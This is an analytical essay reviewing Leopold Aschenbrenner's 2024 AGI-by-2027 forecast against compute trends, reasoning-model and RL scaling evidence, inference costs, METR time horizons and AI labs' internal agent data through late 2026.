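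Before 2024, Cotra had already spread the probability of AGI over amounts of compute in her biological anchors report. The approach assumes that a lack of compute is holding back AGI. If AGI instead depends on an idea that a researcher might have in any year, and that no amount of compute would bring closer, it makes more sense to spread the probability over years.

### What could slow growth before 2030

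Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, four OOMs above GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. It expected power supply to be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. Communication delays between chips would cap runs at somewhere between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that the trends could continue. It gave three credible reasons why they might not hold: a change in investors' mood or in regulation, a shortage of chips or energy, and the automation of research, which could speed things up.

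Epoch's figures imply that growth will slow somewhat before 2030, although people often cite this work as evidence that it won't. Fivefold growth a year from Grok 4 would produce a run of 3.5 × 10^30 FLOP at the end of 2030. That is about 17 times the 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch thought feasible, and within the range where communication delays might stop it. Getting from Grok 4 to 2 × 10^29 takes only 2.6 OOMs in five and a half years, or just under 0.5 a year. That rate is slower than the recent trend and almost exactly what Aschenbrenner assumed.

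Another limit that could matter sooner is the length of training runs. About a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 came from longer runs, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, and runs much longer than a year seem unlikely. Without that third, growth of 4.8-fold a year (0.68 OOMs) would fall to 2.8-fold (0.45 OOMs). By the same analysis, runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, which makes the contribution closer to a fifth and leaves growth at about 0.53 OOMs. GPT-4.5's run took three to five and a half months, so runs could become two to four times longer before reaching a year, and this limit has not arrived yet.

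The other limit is the world's supply of chips. In *Trends in AI*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 OOMs, compared with 0.7 OOMs for training runs. The leading laboratories can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, and that their growth would then depend on growth in the total supply.

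For the laboratories, going from a quarter of the world's compute to all of it would be a factor of four, or 0.6 OOMs. If their compute grows 0.3 OOMs a year faster than the world's supply, they would reach that limit in roughly two years, around the end of 2027. Google and Meta need chips too, so the laboratories will not get the whole supply, and their growth should slow earlier. Chip makers could expand faster, but capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch thinks a further acceleration would take dramatic economic changes. A developer could also put a larger share of its own chips into one run, which would let its largest runs keep growing for longer than its total compute does.

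### How far a slower rate moves the date

Aschenbrenner's best guess of 5 OOMs is based on about half an OOM a year each from physical compute and efficiency. If growth in physical compute falls to 0.3 OOMs a year and efficiency is unaffected, total growth is 0.8 OOMs a year. But efficiency may slow as well, because some methods help more at larger scale and because the budgets that pay for compute also pay for the researchers. If it slows in proportion, the total falls to 0.6. The table also shows the dates for someone who thinks 8 OOMs are enough but 5 are not.

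| Effective compute, OOMs per year | Total by the end of 2027 | 5 OOMs reached | 8 OOMs reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 5.8 | May 2027 | November 2029 |
| 1.0 | 4.8 | March 2028 | March 2031 |
| 0.8 | 3.8 | June 2029 | March 2033 |
| 0.7 | 3.4 | spring 2030 | summer 2034 |
| 0.6 | 2.9 | July 2031 | July 2036 |

These dates assume a constant rate since March 2023. A slowdown that begins later would delay the nearer target much less. If effective compute grows by one OOM a year until the end of 2027 and by 0.6 a year afterwards, it reaches 5 OOMs only weeks later, but 8 OOMs in 2033 instead of 2031. So the slowdown forecast for the late 2020s matters mainly if AGI needs much more compute than Aschenbrenner thinks.

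The row that best describes the years since GPT-4 depends on what counts as efficiency. From GPT-4 to September 2025, the physical compute used to train the best models grew by less than 0.2 OOMs a year. Adding Aschenbrenner's 0.5 for pretraining efficiency gives at most 0.7, which delays his 5 OOMs until 2030. Epoch AI's best guess for the efficiency of all training, including post-training, is one OOM a year. Adding that instead gives 1.2, which puts the 5 OOMs in May 2027, but this sum already includes much of the unhobbling that Aschenbrenner counted separately.

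## Reasoning models and the question of which compute to count

Aschenbrenner left unhobbling out of his totals, but he did suggest how many OOMs one form of it might add. He wrote in June 2024 that GPT-4 could coherently use only a few hundred tokens when reasoning through a problem. He treated each token as a word of inner monologue and assumed that a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens a minute, so a few hundred tokens equal a few minutes of thought and 240,000 equal a 40-hour week. A model that could use millions of tokens well would be doing months of work on one problem. Going from hundreds to millions is 4 OOMs. Aschenbrenner called this gap a "test-time compute overhang" because he thought models already had most of the ability and only needed to learn how to use the time.

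### An exchange rate from a board game

To convert thinking time into training compute, he borrowed a result about Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 small neural networks to play Hex using AlphaZero, DeepMind's method of learning by self-play. AlphaZero combines a network that suggests moves with a search that looks ahead from the current position, so a developer can make the player stronger by training the network for longer or by letting it search more before each move. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let Jones cut the search about fifteenfold without losing strength.

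A factor of 15 is 1.18 OOMs, so 4 OOMs of extra thinking would be worth 4 / 1.18 = 3.4 OOMs of training. Aschenbrenner rounds this to 3 OOMs and compares it very roughly to the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If he had added those 3 OOMs to his forecast for 2027, his best guess would have gone from 5 OOMs to 8.

The extrapolation from Jones's Hex experiments to GPT-4 is long. Jones varied the search from 1 position to 512, or 2.7 OOMs, and the largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, eight OOMs less than GPT-4. For any one network, the gains from more search flattened out. The Hex networks had also practised with a search throughout their training, whereas GPT-4 had no comparable practice at thinking for a long time. Aschenbrenner knew this, and offered the conversion only if a similar relationship held and models had been taught to use the extra tokens.

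Jones's explanation for the exchange rate seems likely to carry over to language models. A search before a move only has to improve play in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up. Likewise, a language model working on one question only has to improve its answer to that question.

### What reasoning training does

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, three months after the essays. The full o1 followed in December. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as o1 and worried investors in chip makers. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025.

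RL training starts with a pretrained model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a numerical answer or code with tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem, each a chain of thought ending in an answer, and the program checks them. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful chains more likely and the failed ones less likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. Nobody has to show the model how to reason, because if checking a step or abandoning a bad approach tends to lead to right answers, the model learns to do it more often. Some developers do first train the model on good chains of thought written by another model.

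Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning shows how small the RL stage can be. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* (2025) estimates its compute from 90 rounds of training, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem, or about 46,000 attempts in all. If each attempt was about 10,000 tokens long, the model generated 460 million tokens. With 14 billion parameters and six FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, under 0.01% of the model's pretraining compute. But Phi-4-reasoning had already been trained on reasoning chains from OpenAI's o3-mini, so it is weak evidence of how much RL a lab needs to build the first model of this kind. DeepSeek's RL stage for R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of what the company had used to pretrain the underlying model. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* points out that this stage cost only about $1 million, while leading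 labs often spend tens of millions on pretraining. Aschenbrenner's guess that "a small amount of RL" might be enough was right for the first generation of reasoning models.

RL lets a model give better answers of the same length and make productive use of much longer ones. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same combined gain, based on the kind of curve Epoch uses to infer undisclosed training compute from benchmark scores. On GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to about nine times as much training compute. The estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on GPQA and two mathematics benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

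About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch looked at showed essentially no gain, and OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing. Epoch also warns that benchmarks tend to pose closed questions with checkable answers, the kind of task RL suits best. A tenfold gain on GPQA may therefore correspond to a much smaller improvement on real work.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, lets users turn its extended thinking off, so the effect of reasoning training can be separated from the effect of longer thinking. Epoch assumed that the model was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, and credited about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, objected that even with thinking off, the new model writes two to three times as many tokens as the old one. In *Evidence that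 Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he plotted scores against the number of tokens, extended the new model's trend line back to the old model's token count, and measured the gap there to find the gain at equal length.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
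| GPQA | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord's split is the better guide to cost, because a developer pays for the training once and for the longer answers with every question. But it can mislead about what caused the gain. Before RL, the model could not have usefully used thirty times as many tokens, so most of the points in the third column also depend on the RL training.

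### Three ways to count one generation

The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet took four months. If Epoch is right that the two models share a base, a forecaster who counts only pretraining compute would record no increase. One who counts all training compute would record a very small increase, since Epoch thinks reasoning models of this period most likely took less than 20% more compute than the models they came from.

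A forecaster who also counts the compute used for each task would record 1.3 to 1.8 OOMs of inference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor with thinking off, and 10 to 20 times more again with thinking on, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many. These OOMs need converting before they can be added to OOMs of training. At the Hex rate they equal 1.1 to 1.5 training OOMs. Ord uses a lower rate, which equates 1,000 times the inference with 100 times the training and gives 0.9 to 1.2.

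| What the forecaster counts | From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | No change | 0 |
| All training compute | Less than 20% more | Under 0.08 |
| Training plus inference per task | Up to 20% more training and 20 to 60 times the tokens | 0.9 to 1.6, in training equivalents |

Aschenbrenner expected effective compute to grow by one OOM a year, or 0.33 OOMs in four months. Anthropic progressed more slowly than that by the first two counts, and three to five times as fast by the third. The third count also fits Epoch's central estimate of a tenfold gain, but Epoch's estimate ranges from 1 to 100, so many other results would fit it too.

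Unlike the other two methods, counting inference doesn't give a single figure for each model, because users choose how long the model thinks. One model's compute can vary by more than an OOM, so a chart with one dot per model has to assume a setting. Regulators face a related problem, because a legal threshold in training FLOP does not account for how long a model thinks after training. Ord discussed the policy consequences in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* in February 2025.

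### How much further RL can scale

The first increases in RL compute added little to the total compute used to train a model. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and RL starts at 1, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total only from 101 to 110. OpenAI said it used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, and Epoch AI interprets this as compute for the RL stage.

| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the last tenfold step |
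|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09x |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8x |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5x |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2x |

Only four months separated o1 from o3. Epoch AI reasoned in 2025 that if developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year, and could then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. R1's 6 × 10^23 FLOP is 2.5 OOMs below a frontier of 2 × 10^26, a gap that tenfold growth every four months would close in ten months. In July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 with a chart that suggested the company was already using about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Epoch also doubted that developers could find or write enough suitable problems, and that the training would carry over to fields where answers are hard to check.

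Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) that scaling RL compute improves models much less than scaling other compute, so progress will slow once RL compute is no longer cheap. He starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot scores on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic axis. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per OOM. Multiplying RL compute by 100 raised it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per OOM. RL therefore needs about twice as many OOMs for the same gain, and Ord concludes that matching a 100-fold increase in inference takes a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

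This figure is rounded. At 16.5 points per OOM, going from 20% to 80% takes 3.6 OOMs, or about 4,300-fold. A later OpenAI chart has scores rising from 26% to 88% over four OOMs of RL, which implies 7,400-fold for the same gain. Ord finds some support in o3, which had ten times as much RL as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens, so one OOM of RL was worth about half an OOM of inference. He suggests the return is poor because a model gets a correction at every token in pretraining, but in RL it gets one verdict on a chain of thought that may run to thousands of tokens. He estimates that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining does.

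He then estimates what another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take. He counts that jump as 100 times the pretraining compute, and cites Jones and a 2023 study by Epoch AI for the claim that this equals about 1,000 times the inference. Doubling the OOMs from three to six gives 1,000,000 times the RL compute. For a model like Grok 4, he calculates, that would take five data centres the size of xAI's for every chip in the existing one, and five years of the world's electricity.

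Jones's own rate gives a lower figure. At that rate, a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth a 225-fold increase in search compute (15 × 15), not 1,000-fold. Doubling those OOMs gives about 50,000 times the RL compute, which is still out of reach. Epoch estimates that the largest run feasible by 2030 would use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 400 times Grok 4's total. Even if a developer put all of the increase into RL, that stage would grow only about 800-fold.

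Ord still expected some further gains. In the October 2025 version of *How Well Does RL Scale?* on his website, he expected one more tenfold step at a tolerable price, and a month later he allowed for a hundredfold one. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he expected the "appreciable slowing" in 2027 or later.

### Epoch's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that when a model can solve a task, more inference often seems to be the cheaper way to improve the result. It also agrees that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs, which cost money at every use.

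Epoch disputes the 10,000-fold figure, which comes from a few points on a chart whose axis had no numbers. Ord partly answers this in the November version with a labelled copy of the chart, which confirms the 100-fold range but adds no data. Epoch's stronger objection is that better methods can change the slope. In one study at much smaller scale, a newer RL method gained more than twice as many points per OOM as an older one. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on RL in 2024, when it was a small part of the total cost.

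Ord's conclusion is very sensitive to the current slope, which the laboratories can measure but outsiders can't. If developers have doubled the slope since o1, an OOM of RL improves performance as much as an OOM of inference, and the required 1,000,000-fold increase falls to 1,000-fold, or 225-fold at the Hex rate. An 800-fold increase by 2030 would then produce roughly one more GPT-sized jump instead of about half of one.

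Overall progress had not slowed by September 2026. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, the best score had risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises an April 2026 report that found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A forecaster who tracked only pretraining would have missed the cause. These results don't refute Ord, who expected the slowdown later and warned that benchmarks that ignore cost may not show it.

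### What a task costs

Epoch also replies that the cost of a given level of ability falls quickly after a model first reaches it, because developers distil large models into small ones, teach models to reason more concisely, and run them on better chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch roughly estimates that such costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that.

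Epoch adds that the trend may slow, since very small models may never become good general agents, and that benchmarks may overstate the abilities of distilled models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given benchmark score had fallen rapidly, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had come from more expensive models. Prices per token do not reflect this higher cost. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the price of a token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but a model that writes thirty times as many tokens at a tenth of the price costs three times as much per answer.

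METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, leaves out cost. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that a model completes half the time, and METR lets each model use compute until its results stop improving. *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) divides the cost of a task by the hours a person would need for it. At the task length where each model was cheapest per hour of human work, xAI's Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour and o3 cost $40, compared with about $120 for a software engineer. At the longest tasks each could manage, GPT-5 cost $120 an hour and o3 cost $350. Since a model fails half the tasks at its time horizon, the cost per completed task at that length is twice the cost per attempt.

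Ord's sample is small, and he suspects that the prices for OpenAI's models were too high, perhaps by several times. He calls the data moderate evidence that the hourly cost rises as tasks get longer. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that most recent progress probably did not depend on such a rise. A model that takes on a job eight times as long and uses eight times the compute is no more expensive relative to a person, and such a gain can repeat. Only a rise in the model's cost as a share of the human cost uses up the limited margin between them. Ord's hourly cost measures nearly the same thing as that share, so he and Redwood mostly disagree about the data. Redwood illustrates its view with invented curves, while Ord has a few real ones based on doubtful prices.

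Cost matters for a dated forecast because a model may be able to do a job long before it can do it for less than a person. If the model's price is M times the human price when it can first do the job, and its price falls by r OOMs a year, it will match the human price after log₁₀(M) / r years.

| First price, relative to a person | Prices fall 10x a year | 5x a year | 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
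| 3x | 6 months | 8 months | 1 year |
| 10x | 1 year | 17 months | 2 years |
| 100x | 2 years | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |

On Ord's prices, o3 at its limit belongs in the first row, or at about 6x once failures are included, so the delay is roughly a year at most if prices keep falling at Epoch's rate, which they may not. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that demand for AI has outgrown the supply of chips, and that rents for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling, have started to rise sharply. It quotes Anton Leicht saying that efficiency gains make last year's best model cheap but don't make the next one cheaper. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* likewise predicts that the newest abilities will get more expensive while small models quickly catch up with today's best.

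Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI doesn't limit how much the system can cost. If a system first did an AI researcher's job at the end of 2027, but cost 100 times the researcher's pay, his date would still be correct. If the cost then fell at Epoch's rate, the system would not become cheaper than the researcher until the end of 2029 or late 2030. The cost matters because the next step in his argument requires millions of copies of the system.

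## The predicted capabilities against the models released by late 2026

Aschenbrenner predicted dates for several abilities short of full AGI, so anyone can check part of his forecast before the end of 2027. The table gives these forecasts in his own words or close to them, with their status in late November 2026.

| Forecast in the 2024 essays | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, the PhD-level science test, will fall | "in the next generation or two" | Met by the end of 2025 |
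| Models "outpace college graduates" | 2025/26 | Partly met: yes on exams, unproven on jobs |
| Models "outcompete PhDs in raw problem-solving smarts" | 2025/26 | Partly met: yes on questions with known answers |
| AI "junior software engineer interns" | "in the next couple years" | Partly met, at about the right time |
| Models "use a computer like a human would" | "soon", and by 2027 | Partly met: most test tasks, with many failures |
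| A drop-in remote worker that works alone for weeks | End of 2027, with wide use starting in 2027/28 | Not yet due, and well short |
| Models do "the work of an AI researcher/engineer" | 2027 | Not yet due; people still supply most of the ideas |

No row in the table counts as a miss. The two hardest forecasts also have the latest dates, and Aschenbrenner worded several others so loosely that a sympathetic reader can find some sense in which they came true. The closest to a miss is his expectation of "truly shocking step-changes" by 2025 or 2026. Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, judges that models broadly met his expectations on benchmarks but that the shocking leap hasn't happened as he described. No measurement can settle whether a leap was shocking, and Aschenbrenner remarks on how quickly people get used to such progress.

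### Tests with known answers

The GPQA forecast is the easiest to grade. Aschenbrenner's starting score of about 60% came from Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which answered each question 32 times and took the most common answer. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) lists 88.4% for GPT-5 without tools and 94.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Dubach says the improvement took roughly 18 months, "almost exactly the prediction window". Aschenbrenner specified a number of generations but no number of months, so his forecast had no such window, but it passes on any reasonable count of generations.

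In a note to the essays, Aschenbrenner writes that models will saturate every benchmark of 2024, and that this mostly reflects how hard it is to make a difficult enough test. GPQA still bears on his forecast about PhDs and problem solving, since the best model now gets about 6% of the questions wrong and PhDs in the relevant field got about 20% wrong. But somebody already knew the answer to each question, which is rarely true of the problems PhDs are paid to work on.

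Because models reach top scores on individual tests so quickly, Epoch AI's capabilities index is a better guide to the overall pace. OpenAI's progress on its internal version of the index has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 on Epoch's since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and possibly different models, so they don't show that progress has sped up, but they do rule out a stall. Neither figure shows how many more points a model needs before it can do a person's job.

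### Using a computer

When a reading group went through the essays in the summer of 2025, computer use looked like the weakest part of the forecast. The group's organiser wrote in AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* that models showed glimmers of competence but that, when sent off to do something on the internet, "mostly they fall on their face".

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks on a computer, at about 40 minutes a task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If a user notices every failure and starts again, the average time per success is 40 / 0.726 = 55 minutes for Astra and 75 / 0.657 = 114 minutes for Sol. By this measure Astra is about twice as fast, mostly because its attempts are shorter.

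These are the company's own numbers, and the times come from a simulation. Aschenbrenner expected the model not only to complete prepared tasks but also to join video calls, message colleagues and read a company's shared documents. He thought developers would add all these abilities "in one fell swoop", but they have added them gradually. A model that fails more than a quarter of the time also still needs somebody to check its results.

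### How long a task can be

A drop-in worker has to work for weeks at a time, and METR's time horizon is the usual measure of progress towards that. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases this measure on more than a hundred software tasks. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter than the usual 50% one.

An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its time-horizon chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the chart can't reliably show whether a model can work for weeks.

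A doubling of the horizon may not always represent the same gain in ability. METR had assumed that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He used item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together, and fitted a curve that could bend. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one, although it is 15 times as long, or almost four doublings. Outside that range, the curve was close to a straight line.

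Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are increases of one order of magnitude. Aschenbrenner's school-age scale has the same problem, because equal steps on a logarithmic axis need not be equal steps in ability. The practical effect is fairly limited. A single doubling time fitted to the whole history includes the stretch that models crossed easily, but recent models are well past it.

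METR has since tried to measure more advanced capabilities with a new suite, which includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 20 November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains on some abilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

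A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which drove the recent gains in mathematics and code, is much harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Extrapolating from the software tasks is therefore a poor way to predict when models will be able to choose one.

### Agents inside the laboratories

AI companies also use their models for real work, and in 2026 OpenAI began to publish the results. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Aschenbrenner had predicted something similar in passing in June 2024, when he wrote that AI "junior software engineer interns" would come within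 a couple of years, well before automated researchers.

Ten weeks later, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported how often its coding agents finish research tasks without help.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An agent that fails at a day's work about two times in three can still sometimes finish a job of several days, so these rates are consistent with the September announcement. But the definition of the intern doesn't include a success rate, which most employers would want to know before using such an agent.

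Fitting the kind of S-shaped curve that METR uses turns the table into a rough time horizon. The log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), are −0.16 for the shorter tasks in October and −0.62 for the longer ones, so each doubling in length lowers them by 0.46. The middle of the 2-to-4-hour range, on a logarithmic scale, is 2.8 hours. The log-odds reach zero, meaning a 50% chance of success, 0.16 / 0.46 = 0.35 doublings below that, at about 2.2 hours. The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes. On these figures the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months.

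Two working weeks are 80 hours, or 5.2 more doublings. If each doubling takes five months, agents would have an even chance of completing such tasks around December 2028. At four months, the pace of METR's chart, they would reach that point in July 2028. Both dates are later than the end of 2027, though within the 2027/28 that Aschenbrenner gives elsewhere for the start of wide automation. The calculation is fragile because it draws a curve through two points and the March value lies below the range of the data. An even chance of success is also a low standard for an agent meant to work alone for weeks, as a colleague would.

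The October horizon is about a seventh of the 16 hours METR had already measured for Claude Mythos Preview on its benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that gaps like this are the main lesson of the in-house data from OpenAI and Google. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messier, and that the gap is growing. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. The rough figures above support his claim about the size of the gap, but at 50% success they show growth only a little slower than METR's. He says little about Anthropic, which by his account has not released data of the same quality.

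OpenAI's tasks are not a random sample, which is a problem for both sides. Researchers may delegate harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide progress, or they may learn which jobs suit the agents, which would exaggerate it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes...* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what people delegate.

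### The parts of a researcher's job

Aschenbrenner calls an AI researcher's job "fairly straightforward". The researcher reads the literature, comes up with questions or ideas, implements experiments to test them, interprets the results, and repeats. Success rates and interviews now provide evidence about some of these steps.

Agents are best at the routine work around experiments. At OpenAI, their success rate was 79% on jobs that involved monitoring a training run, 72% on answering technical questions, 35% on launching a run, 29% on building environments for training and evaluation, and 25% on writing code to serve models.

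Ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, from September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, came from. For the earlier model, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to people. For the later one, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the main ideas. According to Infobae, some also complained that the agents lack research taste and turn out poor work that needs close review before anyone scales it up.

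The same researchers value the agents highly. In one internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. In another, of 101 employees, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months (iXBT). These answers to hypothetical questions show that the agents are useful, but not that they can work alone. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices. Researchers ran agents for an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day. If both figures describe a typical researcher, an hour of agent time costs about $50.

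Anthropic's case is similar but harder to check. METR had access to the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA...* (2026), staff told METR that research there advances mainly with the help of AI and not through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. METR also estimated that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, saying it would help competitors, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment.

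With 13 months left, there is no public evidence of a system that does an AI researcher's whole job. Agents do a growing part of the implementation and have started to help with ideas in one area at one company.

Ordinary offices are further behind. Aschenbrenner expected companies to need "tons of schlep", meaning tedious work, to fit the models of the mid-2020s into their routines. He thought a drop-in worker would be much easier to adopt and might arrive before companies had finished this work, so the economic value of AI could jump suddenly. Harris counts current struggles with integration as a match for this prediction, but this is weak evidence, because adoption would also be slow if the drop-in worker were never coming.

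### What the reviewers graded

Several people have published scorecards of the essays, and they disagree more about what to grade than about the facts. In June 2025, Nathan Delisle audited the growth of compute, efficiency and unhobbling. The audit mostly checks the forecast's inputs, so a reader can accept all of it without taking a view on AGI. A year later, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), by a forum user called Edison, adopted the audit's verdict that the pace was "roughly supported".

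| Reviewer | Evidence up to | Method | AGI by 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Friday | Autumn 2025 | Group reading of the essays, then the organiser's judgment | Undecided |
| Harris | March 2026 | An AI model checks each main claim against sources from the web | Unresolved, but more credible than six months earlier |
| Dubach | May 2026 | Sorts selected forecasts by whether they landed, gained support or reversed | Open |
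| Edison | June 2026 | Grades eight predictions as on track, wrong, open or pending | Open |

AI systems did much of the grading. Harris says that Claude, Anthropic's model, did the substantive analysis, that Google's Gemini criticized it in two rounds, and that he supplied the prompts and the framing. Edison estimates that AI generated more than 30% of the scorecard's text and says that Claude helped substantially with the research behind each verdict. Edison also draws on Harris's evaluation, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than that between two independent reviews. Edison keeps the scorecard up to date on a website and acknowledges an interest in people seeing it.

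Dubach proposes the most general rule, that dated stories hold up well when they describe processes that follow regular trends, such as scaling curves, investment and power use, and badly when they depend on elections and coalitions. The rule fits the forecasts he examined but is less helpful for the drop-in worker, which he doesn't grade. Test scores may follow smooth curves, but whether an agent can replace a colleague also depends on how much checking an employer will accept, for which there is no trend line.

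AGI Friday says that base models since GPT-4, such as GPT-4.5, have disappointed, while unhobbling has done better than expected. It considers OpenAI's reasoning model o3 at least as big a leap as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. If the predicted jump in ability arrives by the end of 2027 but comes entirely from unhobbling, Aschenbrenner will have been right about the date and the result, and he did say that unhobbling would matter. But his argument from straight lines of effective compute would have contributed little to the forecast's success, and forecasters should then trust the same method less for the 2030s.

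### One forecast that passes or fails by its reading

Whether the forecast about college graduates came true depends heavily on the grader's judgment, and even its wording is uncertain. In the PDF of the essays, machines will "outpace college graduates" by 2025/26, but AGI Friday quotes a version with "many college graduates". With "many", a model passes if it beats a good number of the weaker graduates.

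Then there is the question of what they are competing at.

| Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Models score higher on homework and exams | Passed |
| Models score well on prepared knowledge-work tasks | Passed by June 2026 |
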